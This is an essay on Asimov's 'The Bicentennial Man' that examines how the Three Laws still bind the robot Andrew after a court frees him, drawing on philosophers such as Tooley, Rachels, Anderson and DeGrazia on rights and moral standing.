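# Andrew Martin's legal freedom in Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" and the Three Laws that still bind him

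## The story, its world and the Three Laws

In *The Bicentennial Man* (1976), Isaac Asimov follows a household robot named Andrew Martin through the two hundred years between his manufacture and his death. Andrew begins as the property of a family. After about thirty years he asks to buy his freedom, and a court grants it because he understands what freedom is and wants it. The ruling doesn't change his brain, which its makers designed around the Three Laws of Robotics. These ranked rules stop a robot from harming people, make it obey them, and let it protect itself only when doing so conflicts with neither of those duties. Andrew must therefore still obey orders after he is freed, even from a stranger he meets on a road.

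### How the story came to be written

Asimov taught biochemistry at Boston University before he turned to writing full time in 1958. The *SF Encyclopedia*, in its entry *Asimov, Isaac*, ranks him next to Robert Heinlein as the most influential American science-fiction writer of his era. The title of "The Bicentennial Man" came before its plot. In January 1975 Naomi Gordon, a science-fiction fan from Philadelphia, invited him to contribute to an anthology for the bicentennial of the United States. He gave the details in a headnote when he collected the story, and the Spanish edition of the collection, *El hombre del Bicentenario* (1976), includes a translation of the note. Gordon wanted ten stories by leading authors, each built around the phrase "the bicentennial man", with the fan and editor Forrest J. Ackerman in charge. When Asimov objected that the national anniversary would be a hard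 subject for science fiction, Gordon told him that the phrase was the only requirement.

Asimov therefore looked for a different bicentennial. *The Semisesquicentennial Man*, Andrew Liptak's essay for the story's fiftieth year, quotes Asimov's memoir on how he found one. He would write about somebody turning two hundred, so the character would have to be a robot or a very long-lived man. He finished the story on 14 March 1975, about two weeks before the deadline. It was about 15,000 words long, although the contract called for 7,500.

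Then the anthology fell apart. Gordon had medical and family troubles, several authors never delivered, and some of those who did sent in disappointing work. Asimov knew nothing of this until Judy-Lynn del Rey, an editor at Ballantine Books, scolded him for writing for a rival when he was always too busy to write for her. She also complained that he had used something very like a story idea she had suggested long before, about a robot that must choose between buying its freedom and improving its body. Asimov had forgotten the conversation, and in his version the robot gets both. He returned Gordon's advance, took the story back, and gave it to del Rey, who published it in February 1976 in *Stellar 2*, the second volume of her series of original anthologies. The series was an odd place for a story about the nature of freedom. The Science Fiction Awards Database records in *Judy-Lynn del Rey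 : Stellar* that her introduction to the first volume asked for "good old-fashioned stories that are fun to read" and contrasted them with stories designed to be meaningful.

The story won the Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards for best novelette, a category between the short story and the novella. Asimov received the Nebula only after Ursula K. Le Guin refused it for her own story to protest how the Science Fiction Writers of America had treated the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem.

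Del Rey made many small changes before she printed the text, and Asimov restored his own wording for the collection, so printings differ in places. For example, when Andrew's owner tells him to come home from a visit to the manufacturer, Andrew acknowledges the order aloud in the Spanish edition of the collection but says nothing in the Nebula Awards volume.

In *The Complete Robot* (1982), Asimov called "The Bicentennial Man" his favourite of his robot stories and, he thought, the best. He wondered whether he would ever write another serious one. As a young reader he had sorted robot stories into two classes, Robot-as-Menace and Robot-as-Pathos, the second being tales of lovable robots at the mercy of cruel people. He placed "The Bicentennial Man" firmly in the second class. He also said that he had kept strictly to the Three Laws, so by his account Andrew never breaks one, not even when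 he arranges his own death. Asimov does not say in either the headnote or the 1982 introduction whether he thought the court had really made Andrew free.

### Andrew's two centuries

Robots are still rare on Earth, and Gerald Martin, whom Andrew calls Sir, qualifies to own one only because he sits in the Regional Legislature. He buys a robot with a serial number beginning NDR to serve as the household's valet and butler. It comes from United States Robots and Mechanical Men Corporation (U.S. Robots), which makes all robots. Sir's younger daughter, Amanda, cannot manage the letters and calls the robot Andrew. He calls her Little Miss for the rest of her long life. When Andrew carves her a wooden pendant, Sir recognises his talent, sets him to making furniture, and banks half of the proceeds in Andrew's name. Decades later, Andrew offers Sir all his money, nearly six hundred thousand dollars,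 in exchange for his freedom. Sir is offended, but Little Miss changes his mind. A regional court rules in Andrew's favour, and the World Court eventually upholds the decision.

After Sir's death Andrew starts to wear clothes. Two young men stop him on his way to a library and order him about until Little Miss's son George, a lawyer, drives them off. At Little Miss's insistence, George and his son Paul campaign for a law against orders that harm robots. Andrew writes a history of robots. With Paul's help he presses U.S. Robots into moving his brain to a humanlike body, and he then designs artificial organs that he and human patients both use. Paul, the last of the Martins, dies. Andrew now wants the World Legislature to declare him a human being, but most legislators refuse. He concludes that people cannot accept as human someone whose brain may last for centuries, and he has a robot surgeon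 alter it so that it runs down within about a year. (Asimov opens the story with this visit to the surgeon and explains it only near the end.) The World President signs the act on the two-hundredth anniversary of Andrew's construction. Andrew says Little Miss's name as he dies.

By the time Andrew first wears trousers, Earth has millions of robots, and in his region they are nearly as numerous as people, but he is the only one that is free. More than a century later, he tells a legislator that he is still the only free robot.

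### The Three Laws

Asimov first set out the Laws in full in his 1942 story "Runaround". He credited them to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*. In the version that Liptak quotes, Campbell told him in December 1940 that "there are three rules that robots have to follow". Campbell maintained that Asimov already had the rules in his head and needed only to state them. Asimov had grown tired of robots that turn on their makers, and the Laws grew out of his idea of robots as industrial products, "built by matter-of-fact engineers" and fitted with safety features, as he put it in 1982.

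In paraphrase the Laws are these:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, and may not stand by while one comes to harm.
2. A robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break the First Law or the Second.

The exceptions written into the Second and Third Laws set the order of priority among the three. Suppose a guest tells a household robot to fetch his hat from a burning shed. The Third Law alone would keep the robot outside, but the order outranks it, so the robot goes in. If a child then falls into the pond beside the shed, the First Law outranks the order, and the robot leaves the hat to help the child, whatever the guest says. Nobody has to weigh the value of the hat against the value of the robot. George Martin objects to this in a speech during his campaign, saying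 that a human being can order a robot to destroy itself "for any reason, or for no reason".

The Three Laws are built into how a robot's brain works, so the word "law" is slightly misleading. Asimov calls it a positronic brain, and its pathways serve the same purpose as nerve connections in a human one. Early in the story, Sir takes Andrew to Merton Mansky, the chief robopsychologist at U.S. Robots, to ask where the carving comes from. Mansky explains that the mathematics of the pathways is too complicated for anything but approximate solutions, except that "we build everything around the Three Laws", and those are "incontrovertible". Andrew's talent is an accident that the imprecise part of the design allowed, "the luck of the draw" in Mansky's phrase, whereas the engineers made sure of his obedience. Both date from his manufacture, and later changes to his body affect neither, because Sir,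 and afterwards Andrew and his lawyers, take care to keep the brain as it is until the final operation.

The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders, but in the story its effect depends on how forceful the order is. When the elder Martin daughter, Miss, orders Andrew to play, he objects that Sir has already told him to clean. She replies that her father only said he hoped Andrew would see to it: "That's not much of an order. I order you." Andrew obeys her. Nearly two centuries later, he uses a forceful order himself, on a robot surgeon who will not carry out a damaging operation on a human being. Andrew tells the surgeon that he, the patient, is a robot too, so the First Law does not forbid the operation. He then gives the order very firmly. Because he looks so much like a man, this activates the Second Law "sufficiently to carry the day", even though he has just said he is a robot.

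The scene with Miss also shows how broadly the Second Law applies. She is a child, and she does not own Andrew. But the Law covers human beings in general, so a guest or a passer-by can command a robot just as its owner can. Asimov had already raised this difficulty in "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him", a 1974 story that he reprinted beside this one in *The Complete Robot*. In it, a research director at U.S. Robots asks whether a robot must obey a child, an idiot or a criminal, and what it should do when two people give it conflicting orders. He has robots built that can judge who is fit to command them, and two of these robots conclude that the fittest human beings they have met are each other. That is Asimov's Menace story, and it suggests why an engineer might prefer a robot that obeys regardless of who is speaking. Andrew is a robot of the older sort. He can tell a firm order from a weak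 one, and he initially assumes that Sir's earlier instruction comes first, but he cannot dismiss an order because the speaker has no right to give it.

### Ownership, statute and built-in Law

Three things can constrain a robot in Andrew's position, and much of the confusion about his freedom, among both characters and readers, comes from treating them as the same.

A robot's owner may keep it, profit from it or give it up. U.S. Robots asks nine times to have Andrew back for study, and Sir can refuse each time because he bought Andrew outright. Sir could also have kept all the money Andrew earned. When Andrew asks for his freedom, he acknowledges that he has had the use of his money only by Sir's "voluntary act".

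Human law governs what people may own and what they may do with it. It also determines who qualifies to buy a robot and whether a robot can have a bank account. The family's lawyer, John Feingold, finds no precedents for a robot having an account and advises Sir to set up a trust and wait for someone to sue. Courts and legislatures make these laws and can change them, and people sometimes break them.

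Engineers build the Three Laws into a robot's brain, and a judge cannot change them. A ruling can end Sir's ownership of Andrew, and a statute can make it punishable to order a robot to hurt itself. But if someone gives the order anyway, the Laws in the robot's brain still apply.

The characters run into this problem as soon as the case is won. Little Miss assures her father that his remaining responsibility for Andrew will be no burden, because the Three Laws still hold. "Then how is he free?" Sir asks. Andrew replies, "Are not human beings bound by their laws, Sir?" This is a good reply up to a point, since nobody thinks a citizen must live without constraint to be free. However, it uses "law" in two senses. A person who dislikes a statute can disobey it and take the consequences, or try to get it repealed, but Andrew can do neither with the Second Law. A closer human equivalent would be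 a compulsion that any stranger could trigger by speaking in the right tone of voice.

Formal emancipation is a change of legal status from owned to free, whatever else stays the same. Autonomy is governing one's own actions by one's own judgment and aims. Andrew has some autonomy well before he has any legal freedom. While he is still Sir's property, Sir hands him a block of wood and an electric knife and tells him to make anything he wants, and Andrew comes up with the design himself. Emancipation does not make his autonomy complete. Shortly after the court decision, Little Miss's son, whom Andrew has always called Little Sir, says that a free robot should not call anyone by such a name and that Andrew must call him George. George means this as a courtesy between equals, but "his preference was phrased as an order," Asimov writes, "so Andrew called him George".

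## The hearing that freed Andrew

### Andrew's money and his offer

Andrew had money to offer only because Little Miss made her father, Sir, charge for the carvings he used to give away. When Sir called her greedy, she replied that the money was for the artist, a word Andrew had to look up. By the time Sir asked Feingold whether a robot could have a bank account, Andrew's chairs were selling for as much as five hundred dollars and his work had put two hundred thousand dollars in the bank. Feingold agreed to defend the arrangement if anybody challenged it, and asked for a carved plaque as his retainer. When he asked Andrew what he planned to do with the money, Andrew said he would pay for things that Sir would otherwise have to buy.

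For years Andrew paid for his own repairs and for every new device that could improve his body, and his savings still grew to nearly six hundred thousand dollars. Meanwhile he and Little Miss talked about freedom. He put off asking Sir for it because he was afraid of hurting him. He finally asked after Little Miss had a son, when he felt that Sir had someone to replace the wife and elder daughter who had moved away.

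Andrew knew that his offer to buy his freedom had a legal weakness. Sir could have kept all the money from the start, so he gained nothing by accepting it in exchange for Andrew's freedom. Enslaved people who saved to buy themselves often faced the same difficulty. The bargain made sense only because Sir already treated the money as Andrew's.

Sir flushed and walked out. Little Miss then argued with him in front of Andrew, since for thirty years nobody in the family had thought it mattered what a robot overheard. She asked why he took the request as an insult. She said Andrew would stay and remain loyal because he couldn't help it, and that all he wanted was "a form of words". Sir thought a robot could not know what freedom was. He also warned that only a court could free Andrew, and that a court might notice the bank account and rule that robots cannot earn money. Andrew replied that even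 the chance of freedom was worth the money. After Sir's death, Little Miss told Andrew that his wanting to be free had hurt the old man.

The philosopher Paul Richard Blum (2016), in *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, points out that Sir turns to the law instead of haggling over the price, and infers that freedom in the story cannot be bought. Sir's later explanation for accepting the money supports this inference. He tells Andrew that he is taking it "only because you won't feel free otherwise".

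### The arguments in court

Sir had given in by the time the case came to court, but a group of people outside the family brought a class action (a suit that a few people bring on behalf of many) to stop the emancipation. The regional attorney spoke for them. Asimov never identifies these people or says what harm they expected.

The attorney repeated one point, that the word "freedom" has no meaning when applied to a robot because only a human being can be free. If he was right, Andrew's request misused the word, and no evidence of his intelligence or misery could support it. But the attorney gave no reason for restricting the word to humans, and ordinary speakers don't restrict it that way.

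In the year the story appeared, the philosopher James Rachels (1976) objected to a definition of the same kind in *Do Animals Have a Right to Liberty?* He quotes J. R. Lucas, who held that freedom in its central sense belongs to a rational agent who can act as seems best to him without external constraint. Anyone who starts from that definition will never ask whether an animal has a right to be free. Yet a lion is free in its own habitat but not in a zoo, and everyone understands what it means to set a bird free. Rachels therefore rewrites the definition so that any being is free when it can do as it pleases without external constraint. Under that definition, the attorney would have needed facts to show that nothing pleases a robot or that Sir's ownership did not constrain Andrew.

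Little Miss spoke next, asking the judge to listen to her meaning and ignore her wording. She conceded that Andrew was already free in some ways, since for at least twenty years nobody in the family had ordered him to do anything he might not have done of his own accord. But they could still order him to do anything they liked, as harshly as they liked, because he was a machine that belonged to them. She asked why they should have that power over him when he owed them nothing and they owed him a great deal for his long service and the money he had earned them.

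She was complaining about the power itself, which the family hardly used, and she came closer than anyone else at the hearing to describing what was wrong with Andrew's position. But she misidentified the source of that power, and nobody in the courtroom mentioned the Three Laws. The Martins could command Andrew because of the Second Law, not because they owned him, so they could order him about just as easily after their ownership ended.

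Her appeal to his service, which the judge did not adopt, has a different drawback. It makes freedom a reward, so a robot that had only swept floors would have a weaker claim than Andrew, and a new robot would have none.

She then played the request down. Even if the law forbade the family to keep Andrew in involuntary servitude, she said, he would go on serving them voluntarily. Freeing him would be "a trick of words only", which would give him everything while the family would lose nothing. This was a shrewd argument to make to a judge who was nervous about making new law. But her claim that Andrew would serve by choice contradicted what she had said at home, where she had assured her father that Andrew could not help being loyal.

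It is also hard to see how a mere trick of words could give anyone everything. Blum answers that people who already have freedom can regard it as a label, while the person who wants it regards it as essential. On this reading, the family would only change what it called Andrew, but he would hear others acknowledge what he already took himself to be. That fits his willingness to spend his whole fortune on freedom. But the assurance that freedom would cost the family nothing depended on Andrew's staying. If he had moved away and kept his later earnings, the Martins would have lost a good deal.

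The judge, who seemed to be holding back a smile, told Little Miss that no statute or precedent bound him, but that people had always assumed, without saying so, that only a man could enjoy freedom. He could make new law, which a higher court might reverse, but he was unwilling to go against that assumption lightly, so he questioned Andrew himself.

The judge asked Andrew why he wanted to be free and how it would matter to him. Andrew asked whether the judge would wish to be a slave. The judge rejected the comparison, since Andrew was a perfectly good robot and, from what he had heard, a genius, and asked what more Andrew could do if he were free. The judge was treating freedom as a matter of how much a person can do, and by that measure Andrew had little to gain. Andrew admitted this: "Perhaps no more than I do now, Your Honor, but with greater joy." Then, answering the attorney, he said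 he had heard people claim in the courtroom that only a human being could be free, but it seemed to him that "only someone who wishes for freedom can be free", and he wished for it.

Andrew's remark fails as a deduction. If wishing for freedom is only a necessary condition for being free, his wish shows that he meets one requirement, but there may be others. The remark works better as a reply to the attorney, because Andrew's qualification for freedom at least has something to do with freedom, while the attorney's depended on what a person is made of.

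Blum goes much further and treats the remark as defining freedom as the desire to be free, together with the enjoyment of being the agent of one's own life. He concludes that the court merely admitted in its verdict that freedom lies outside the law. This explains why Andrew talks of joy, but it would make the hearing almost pointless, because Andrew would have been free before it began. The judge believed that he was making new law, and Sir had insisted that only a legal act would be enough. Andrew needed the court at least to end Sir's ownership of him, which his desire for freedom could not do.

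### What the judge decided

Andrew's stated wish for freedom "cued the judge", Asimov writes. In the crucial sentence of his decision, the judge held that nobody may refuse freedom to an object whose mind is "advanced enough to grasp the concept and desire the state". Asimov kept this wording in *The Complete Robot*. Blum enjoys the irony of "object" and "mind" appearing in the same phrase. The judge freed Andrew even though he accepted the opposition's view that Andrew was a thing.

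The judge's sentence sets two conditions, understanding freedom and desiring it. A robot librarian might explain the history of liberty to visitors without wanting any, and a fox in a trap struggles to get out, presumably without a concept of freedom. The sentence protects neither of them. As far as the judge could tell, Andrew met both conditions, because he argued sensibly about freedom and said that he wanted it.

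The judge also said only that understanding and desiring freedom is enough to protect a being from being denied it. He did not say that both are necessary, so beings that lack either one may still have some other claim to freedom, or they may have none.

The judge also did not explain what freedom includes. Asimov gives only one sentence of his reasoning, which leaves open whether people may still give Andrew orders, whether he may refuse them, and whether he may own property or make contracts. A rule against denying someone freedom is only as definite as its idea of freedom. Little Miss had at least described a particular power she wanted ended, while the judge protected "the state" without defining it.

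The only other term of the court order that Asimov reports is that Sir remained responsible for Andrew. Asimov doesn't say what this responsibility covered or who took it over when Sir died. The term is odd in a grant of freedom, since courts make parents responsible for children and owners responsible for dogs, but a free adult is normally responsible for himself.

Sir added his own terms. Andrew could choose his own jobs, and Sir would give him no more orders except "Do as you please." Andrew moved into a two-room house that the family had remodeled for him, with a library in one room and a workshop and storeroom in the other. He took commissions and worked harder than ever until he had paid for the house and the family signed it over to him. So in practice he could own a home, although the judge's sentence did not mention property.

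The philosopher David DeGrazia argues in *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022) that an agent can act autonomously if it can act intentionally, with sufficient understanding, sufficiently free of controlling influences, and in the light of its own values. The judge's questions addressed Andrew's understanding and values, but he never asked about controlling influences. The Second Law makes that condition hard for Andrew to meet because it requires him to obey human orders.

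### Tooley's account of rights

In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson uses the story to discuss how people ought to treat intelligent machines. She believes the judge was applying a criterion for rights that Michael Tooley had proposed. She quotes a later version of Tooley's argument, but he had already made it in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), four years before Asimov published the story. The judge's rule does resemble Tooley's, but the two differ in a way that affects who gets protection.

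Tooley wanted to know what a being must be like to have a right to life, and he started from rights in general. Suppose a woman asks a friend to smash a vase that belongs to her. The friend does not violate her right to the vase by smashing it. Tooley infers that the duties which go with a right depend on what its holder wants. As a first approximation, A has a right to X if, supposing that A desires X, other people have a prima facie obligation not to deprive A of it. (A prima facie obligation is one that holds unless something weightier overrides it.)

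Tooley refined this account because a machine that looks for an electrical outlet when its batteries run low behaves as though it desired a recharge. He takes it as a conceptual truth that things without consciousness, such as ordinary machines, have no rights. He therefore adds that to have a right to X, A must be a subject of experiences and other mental states and must be capable of desiring X.

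Tooley then argues that to desire something is to desire that some proposition be true, which requires understanding the proposition and having the concepts that make it up. A being with no concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences therefore cannot want to go on existing as one, and on his account it has no right to life. He accepts that this excludes newborn babies.

Applied to freedom instead of life, Tooley's argument closely resembles the judge's statement. A being can have a right to freedom only if it can want freedom, and it can want freedom only if it grasps the concept. If Tooley is right about that last step, one of the judge's two conditions, grasping the concept, is redundant, because any mind that desires freedom must already meet it.

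But Tooley names something that a being must have before it can hold a right, whereas the judge names something that is enough to secure one. The version that Anderson quotes, in which Tooley says that an entity "cannot" have a right "unless" it meets his condition, has the same form as the 1972 argument. The regional attorney could have accepted Tooley's claim and still asked the judge to rule against Andrew, on the ground that a right to freedom also requires being human.

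Tooley himself would have resisted that. He was inclined to think his condition for a right to life was sufficient as well as necessary, though he didn't argue for this because his case didn't need it. He also denied that species matters in itself. He imagined a chemical that turns kittens into cats able to think and talk, and said it would be indefensible to give human beings a right to life and refuse it to such cats. Elsewhere in the essay, he expected most people to accept the principle that nobody should enslave an organism that has experiences, can think and use language, and has harmed no one. Anyone who extended that principle to robots could free Andrew without asking whether he wished for freedom, provided that he has experiences.

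Anderson obscures that proviso when she compares the ruling with Tooley's criterion. Her summary of the story gives the judge's sentence in full, but the comparison omits the words "with a mind". The omission matters because a machine's claim is most likely to fail on Tooley's requirement of consciousness, and "mind" is the only word in the judge's sentence that comes near that requirement.

### Infants, animals and contented slaves

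A newborn baby neither understands freedom nor wants it. This does not rule out freedom under the judge's rule, since he did not make understanding and desire necessary. If Andrew's own remark were the test, however, babies could not be free. Tooley's account similarly implies that babies have no right to freedom, although one of his footnotes suggests how to soften this. He considers a young child who stands to inherit an estate but cannot yet understand what it would mean to want one. He says the child has no right to the estate now but will come to have it, and that nobody else has a right to it in the meantime. Similarly, a baby could lack a right to freedom for now without anyone else having a right to own the baby.

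Animals are a harder case. Tooley thinks creatures without language can have beliefs and desires, so he leaves open how many rights they have. He suggests that even a newborn kitten has a right not to be tortured, because it can want a sensation to stop without having any idea of a self. Wanting to be free takes more than that if the animal must first have the concept of freedom.

Rachels would drop the requirement to grasp the concept. One reason he considers for people's right to liberty is that their other interests suffer without it, and many animals' interests suffer too. A pathologist who studied the animals in a Philadelphia zoo found sharply higher rates of heart disease, cancer and ulcers. In another study, experimenters shut six-week-old monkeys in a steel chamber for forty-five days, and their behaviour remained severely depressed throughout the next nine months of observation.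 Rachels concludes that an animal that suffers in captivity has at least a prima facie right to liberty, whatever it understands. He adds that most insects may have needs so limited that they have no interest in freedom.

If freedom depended on suffering, a lion in a zoo would have a stronger case than Andrew. The Martins were kind to him and let him do the work he enjoyed, and he told the judge that he might do no more as a free robot than he did already. The only harm he could point to was the loss of some joy. He won because the judge asked what he wanted, and he might have lost if the judge had asked how much he was suffering.

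The simple version of Tooley's analysis has a different weakness when applied to a contented slave. Tooley imagines captors who condition someone to want a life of slavery and then enslave him. On the simple version, they have done him no wrong, because he does not want the freedom they deny him. Tooley finds this unacceptable, so he allows that people can violate a person's right to something he does not currently want, if he would want it but for conditioning, an emotional disturbance or temporary unconsciousness. The person must still have the concepts needed to want it.

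Whether the judge's rule protects such a person depends on whether a mind "advanced enough to" understand and desire freedom must actually desire it or only be able to. If ability is enough, the rule protects the conditioned slave and any robot intelligent enough to form the wish, whether or not it ever does. But the judge was persuaded by Andrew's declaration that he actually wished for freedom, which supports the narrower reading that the mind must desire it. Under that reading, a manufacturer could avoid the ruling by making robots that never want to be free.

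### Whether Andrew meant it

All of this assumes that Andrew understands freedom and wants it. The attorney never raised this obvious question, but Sir had raised it at home when he said that Andrew could not know what freedom was because he was a robot. A modern sceptic would say that a robot asks for freedom only because somebody programmed it to. Anderson thinks that no amount of suitable behaviour would satisfy every such sceptic in real life, and she returns to this problem with nearly every criterion she discusses.

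Little Miss said of Andrew, "I don't know what he feels inside," and told her father, Sir, that she didn't know what Sir felt inside either. She said Andrew reacted to abstract ideas as the two of them did, and asked what else could count. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. Nobody can observe another person's experience directly, so everyone relies on what other people say and do. Little Miss was asking her father to accept from Andrew the kind of evidence that he accepted from her.

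The two cases aren't quite equal, though. Sir could judge his daughter by more than her behaviour, because she had the same sort of brain as he did, and he knew from his own case that such a brain can produce experience. Similarly, DeGrazia points out that researchers who want to know whether an animal is conscious can compare its nervous system with a human one and consider what consciousness might have done for its ancestors. Neither method works for a robot, which has no neurons or ancestors. Tooley raised the same worry in a note about Martians, writing that if their nervous systems were radically different from human ones, people might not be justified in attributing experiences to them, and would then not be justified in attributing rights to them either. This is probably the best argument the attorney could have used.

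That leaves conversation as the main evidence. DeGrazia thinks well of an interview test developed by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner. The interviewer asks about ideas that seem hard to discuss convincingly without conscious experience, such as leaving one's body, surviving death, or whether one person's red might look like another's green. A well-read robot could repeat good answers from books, so the testers restrict what it can learn beforehand.

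Andrew would have made a poor subject for this test. As her first evidence that he understood freedom, Little Miss said he had "read everything in the library". A sceptic could reply that he had learned there both the idea of freedom and what to say about it. That explanation is less likely because Asimov later describes Andrew's own books as mostly about woodworking, art and furniture design, with none on the ways of human beings. But Andrew could also have learned these things from years of conversation with Little Miss. The judge had the chance to examine him at length but asked only three questions.

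Some sceptics would grant that Andrew wants freedom but object that the wish is not his own, because somebody put it there. Little Miss's reply does not address this objection, but DeGrazia's does. He argues that people get their values from their biology and surroundings, and nobody concludes that they have no values. A robot that learns from experience and acts on what it has learned has gone beyond its original program in much the same way. Andrew is a good example, since his makers didn't intend him to carve, let alone go to court. U.S. Robots wanted predictable products and had no reason to build one that would ask for its freedom.

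Little Miss is the likelier source of an implanted wish. She had discussed freedom with Andrew for years while he kept postponing the request, and she told Sir that she had "made him" bring it up. Andrew had to obey her orders and was devoted to her, so he might have come to want freedom because she wanted it for him. Nobody at the hearing considered this. Andrew goes on seeking legal recognition long after her death, which counts against this explanation, but the judge could not have known that.

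Readers also have evidence that the court lacked. As Blum notes, Asimov tells the whole story in the third person but from Andrew's point of view, so they learn what Andrew thinks in private. Still, Asimov immediately qualifies his statement that Andrew was fond of the two Martin girls. He explains that the girls affected Andrew's actions as fondness would have affected a human being's, and that Andrew called it fondness because he knew no other word.

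### Other tests of moral standing

Anderson's larger question is whether Andrew has moral standing, meaning that he counts morally for his own sake. She applies criteria from several philosophers besides Tooley and concludes that he meets most, and possibly all, of them.

Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian, held that what matters is whether a being can suffer. He rejected reason and speech as tests, partly because a grown horse or dog does better on them than a newborn baby. Andrew would pass those tests easily. Anderson cites three passages as evidence that he can also feel. He says he enjoys woodworking because it makes the circuits of his brain "somehow flow more easily", he questions the judge about slavery, and he later quivers when two men threaten to take him apart. She admits that this is a bit of a stretch. The question to the judge is especially weak evidence, since a being might prefer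 not to be a slave without suffering as one. DeGrazia's account of sentience suits Andrew better. It includes satisfaction, frustration and any form of caring, so a robot with no bodily sensations could qualify if it cared whether it achieved its aims.

Immanuel Kant required self-consciousness, which Anderson finds in what Andrew tells the robot surgeon about himself in the opening scene. She acknowledges that a machine might produce such sentences without understanding them.

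Tibor Machan thinks that only moral agents, whom others can expect to behave morally, have rights, and that only human beings qualify. Anderson replies that this would deprive young children of rights, and that Machan has confused having rights with having duties. She also thinks that Andrew qualifies as a moral agent. An agent is morally responsible only if it intends what it does and could, in some sense, have done otherwise, and she argues that Andrew shows both by finding creative ways to follow the Three Laws. But someone who can choose between several ways of obeying a rule may still be unable to break it, and Machan could fairly say that moral agency requires the ability to break it.

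Mary Anne Warren lists six marks of a person: sentience, emotionality, reason, the capacity to communicate, self-awareness and moral agency. Anderson sees difficulty only with emotionality, which she thinks Andrew clearly shows just once, when he says Little Miss's name as he dies. She doubts that emotionality should count for much, because emotions often stop people from acting morally, and the legislators who later oppose Andrew are moved by emotional antipathy. But Andrew shows more emotion than she allows. He delayed asking for his freedom for years because he feared hurting Sir, and in court the only benefit he claimed for freedom was joy.

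Passing these tests would not by itself have won the case. A dog has moral standing by Bentham's criterion, but its owner may still keep it on a lead. The tests bear more directly on whether anyone should have built the Three Laws into Andrew, a question nobody put to the judge. Anderson concludes that building them into a robot like him is immoral because they require a being with moral standing to live as a slave.

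Anderson has a further argument for people who doubt that Andrew has moral standing. Kant believed that animals lack moral standing, but he condemned cruelty to them because he thought it hardens people towards one another. Anderson thinks this reasoning applies more strongly the more a robot resembles a human being, and that Kant would therefore have rejected laws that let people mistreat such a robot. As evidence, she notes that the two men who threaten Andrew go on to insult the man who comes to his rescue. One insult is weak evidence, because nothing in the story suggests that the men treated people better before they met a robot.

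## The attack on the road to the library

More than forty years after the ruling, when Sir was dead and Andrew had begun to wear clothes, Andrew decided to walk to the library in town. He wanted books about human beings and felt that a free robot should not ask George to bring them. He left a note on his worktable saying where he had gone. He lost his way because the landmarks didn't look like the symbols on his map. When two men of about twenty came towards him across a field, he asked them for directions and called them "sirs".

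The two men discussed Andrew before speaking to him. The taller one worked out from Andrew's clothes that he must be the free robot from the old Martin place, and Andrew confirmed it by giving his name.

### The orders

The tall man told Andrew to take off his clothes. Andrew hesitated because he had not heard an order in that tone for so long that his Second Law circuits had "momentarily jammed". The man repeated the order more firmly, and Andrew slowly undressed. Only the Second Law applied, since undressing neither harmed a human being (First Law) nor damaged Andrew (Third Law). Andrew had told George that he felt bare without clothes, but the Three Laws do not protect a robot's feelings or dignity.

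Next the man told Andrew to stand on his head. Andrew began to explain that his head was not meant for that, but the man told him to try anyway. He tried, and fell heavily. Asimov names no Law here, but the Third probably prompted the protest, since a metal robot that falls over may damage itself. But the Second Law overrides the Third, so Andrew could object but not refuse.

The man's order to "just lie there" did the most of the three orders to put Andrew in danger, although it sounds the mildest. Andrew soon saw George coming over a rise and wanted to signal to him, but he couldn't, because the order stayed in force without the man having to repeat it or stand guard.

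The men then talked about taking Andrew apart. One asked whether he would let them, and the other asked how he could stop them. Asimov gives two reasons why he couldn't. If they ordered him forcefully enough not to resist, the Second Law would override the Third. Even without such an order, he could not defend himself "without possibly hurting them", which would break the First Law. Because even possible harm was ruled out, Andrew would have to be confident that no push or struggle would injure either man, and a robot as heavy as he was could hardly be.

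Andrew quivered as he lay there. Anderson thinks he quivered because he realised he could not protect himself, and uses this as evidence that Andrew can suffer. But Asimov mentions the quiver immediately after the point about breaking the First Law, so Andrew may have quivered at the thought of hurting the men.

The tall man pushed at Andrew with his foot and decided that they would need tools to take him apart. His friend suggested ordering Andrew to do it himself: "It would be fun to watch him try." This plan required no tools or strength because the Second Law takes priority over the Third. They never gave the order, although Anderson says in her summary that they did. The tall man wanted to get Andrew off the road first in case anyone came along, and then George arrived.

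### George's rescue

George was far too old to fight even one of the men. He told Andrew to stand up, which cancelled the order to lie still, and asked him what they had been doing. George then told the men that the robot had been with his family for more than seventy-five years and valued the family above everyone else. He said he would ask Andrew for protection, telling him that the two men were planning to kill George, and that Andrew would choose George over them. He then announced that he was in danger from the men and ordered Andrew to move towards them. Andrew did, and they ran away.

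George's announcement appealed to the First Law, but it had no effect on Andrew because a robot responds to the danger it perceives. Andrew said afterwards that he couldn't have hurt the men because he could see they were not attacking George. He moved because the Second Law required him to obey George. Walking towards two people does not injure them, so the First Law did not prevent him from obeying, and George said the men's own fears did the rest.

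The bluff could easily have failed. The men could have ordered Andrew to stop, leaving him with two conflicting orders. Even if they had really attacked George, it isn't clear what Andrew would have done. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm, but it gives no guidance when the only way to save one person is to hurt another. George claimed that Andrew would defend him because of his attachment to the family, but the Laws do not distinguish friends from strangers.

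George had to pretend that he was the one in danger, because a robot may not attack a man to save itself. He rescued Andrew by giving him an order, and the two men had been giving him orders too.

### Nobody's property

The men used Andrew's legal status to justify themselves. The one with the bulbous nose said that if Andrew belonged to nobody, "it could be ours as much as someone else's". The tall one asked who would object, since "We're not damaging property." They were treating Andrew as an abandoned object, which anybody who finds it may keep or break.

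The first remark is wrong about the ruling. The judge had said that nobody may deny freedom to a mind like Andrew's, so two strangers could not become his owners by coming across him. The second remark is harder to answer. While Sir owned Andrew, anyone who broke him would have had to face a wealthy politician whose robot made valuable furniture. The law protected Andrew then as Sir's property. The ruling ended that protection, and Asimov mentions no law at this point in the story against damaging a robot that nobody owned. When George confronted the men, the tall one asked what it had to do with George "if you don't own him".

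Ownership would not have stopped Andrew from obeying, but the men would have had more reason to fear the consequences.

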